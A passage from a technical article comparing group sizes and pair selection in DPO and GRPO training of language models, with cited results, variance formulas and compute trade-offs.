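| 2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Half the pool gave most of the benefit. Going from two responses to eight improved results with every loss by at least 3.2 points. Going from eight to sixteen improved them by only 0.3 points with the all-pairs loss and 1.4 with the Margin loss, and worsened them by 0.9 with Softmax-DPO. RIMS also lost accuracy on one dataset as its groups grew.

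As in the main comparison, larger groups required more training computation. The table shows that the additional responses help when computation is unlimited, but not that they are the best use of limited computation.

### Choosing pairs on a fixed budget

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random pairs with active selection on a fixed labelling and training budget. Before the judge labels the pairs, the active method picks the prompts where the model is most uncertain about its answer, then the pairs whose implicit scores differ most. A large difference means the model either orders the pair correctly or is badly wrong, and the method can't distinguish the two cases without the labels.

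Active selection did not consistently improve win rates over random pairs. With a strong reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained with either method won about 50% to 60% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

Active selection's one clear benefit was stability in a fragile model. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random pairs lowered its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Active selection changed it by less than half a point. The standard deviations for random pairs were about 15 points, because only some runs collapsed.

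The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, tested only one active method, and did not test best-versus-worst selection. They suggest that an elaborate choice of pairs may not be worth the extra work, but they don't show how many pairs to take from each prompt.

### Two responses or sixteen in GRPO

Research on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes closer to answering that question. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses, often called rollouts, to each prompt. It then makes each response more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

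Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, show that when answers are either right or wrong, GRPO's basic update points in the direction

average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of incorrect answers

This is also the direction of the Margin loss. With two responses, GRPO either compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, much like DPO, or learns nothing because the two rewards are equal.

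Wu and colleagues compared groups of two and sixteen responses per question on mathematics, making ten passes over 7,500 training questions. Groups of two required 150,000 responses in total, and groups of sixteen required 1.2 million. Each update used 512 responses, which came from 256 questions with groups of two and 32 with groups of sixteen. Training with groups of two therefore had an eighth as many updates, so they made its learning rate eight times as high.

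Across five combinations of model and training data, average accuracy on five tests was 22.4% before training, 38.3% with groups of two and 39.4% with groups of sixteen. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement seen with groups of sixteen, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. Wu and colleagues' headline figure is 98.1%, but it compares final performance, which includes the accuracy the models had before training. They didn't try the higher learning rate with groups of sixteen, which might have improved those results or made training unstable.

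In a longer run on one dataset, they replaced any group of two whose answers were both right or both wrong. Training with groups of two then reached a higher score in less time than training with groups of sixteen. Of their tests, this is the closest to a comparison at equal compute.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training fluctuated more with groups of two responses than with groups of four or eight. But each step took more computation with the larger groups, so this doesn't show that they make training steadier for the same amount of computation.

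### Wasted groups and hard prompts

The obvious drawback of small groups is that many contain nothing to compare. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of k contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* uses this formula to explain why GRPO wastes many of its groups. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of two is useful 9.5% of the time and a group of sixteen 56%. But sixteen responses could instead be spread over eight similar questions, two for each, which would give 0.76 useful groups on average. Small groups therefore don't necessarily produce fewer useful comparisons from the same number of responses.

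Small groups of responses give hard questions less weight relative to easier ones, and a higher overall learning rate can't correct this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how large a group must be for its average gradient to come close to the size it would have in a very large group. About 10 responses are enough for a question that the model gets right half the time, but a question with a 5% success rate needs about 70. With groups of two, the average gradient is 50% of its large-group size for the first question and 22% for the second.

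Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, held the number of responses per update at 1,024 and varied the group size from 4 to 128, so larger groups meant fewer prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K five times at each setting, and a group size of 32 gave the highest average accuracy at nearly every checkpoint. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the study didn't include groups of two. The results favour fairly large groups, but too weakly to contradict those of Wu and colleagues.

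According to their theory, the trade-off arises because larger groups estimate each prompt's average reward more accurately but leave room for fewer prompts. Using fewer prompts adds error because gradients differ from prompt to prompt. The best group size balances these two sources of error.

### More pairs per prompt or more prompts

DPO doesn't estimate an average reward, but the all-pairs loss involves a similar balance. As before, let a² and b² be the gradient variance due to the preferred and rejected responses, and c² the variance due to their combination. Let v be the variance between prompts. If a training step uses R responses in total, with G per prompt split equally between preferred and rejected, the gradient's variance is

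[G · v + 2(a² + b²) + 4c²/G] / R

At the start of training c² is zero, so the noise is lowest with G = 2, meaning one pair from each of as many prompts as possible. Later the weights differ and larger groups can become worthwhile, and the best size is G = 2c/√v. The formula assumes that new prompts are available and that the quality of the preferred and rejected responses doesn't depend on G.

None of these studies has tested this for DPO with equal computation. Leng and colleagues' all-pairs run on Olmo 7B used about 146,000 prompts with sixteen responses each, or 2.3 million responses. Those responses could instead form 1.17 million pairs with each response used only once, which allows two informative comparisons.

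One alternative would divide each prompt's sixteen responses into eight pairs and put them in different batches. Every response would still appear exactly once, so any difference from the all-pairs run would come from comparing the responses together instead of in separate pairs. The other would take one random cross pair from each of 1.17 million prompts. Comparing the two would show whether new prompts help more than additional responses to old ones.

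The result would also depend on whether the comparison counts the computation for generating and scoring responses as well as for training. If the pipeline has to sample and score sixteen responses before it can choose a pair, the version with more prompts needs 18.7 million responses, eight times as many as the other two. That version could make the best use of training computation and still require the most computation overall. A fair test would report the computation for generation, scoring and training separately, and tune β and the learning rate for each method.

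*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies another open question for GRPO that also applies here, which is how many responses to use in each update. With a fixed total budget, more responses per update make the gradient more accurate but leave fewer updates. The paper also suggests varying the number of responses by prompt, since very easy and very hard prompts may gain little from more of them. For DPO, that could mean sampling a few responses first, then adding more only if another useful comparison seems likely based on their scores.
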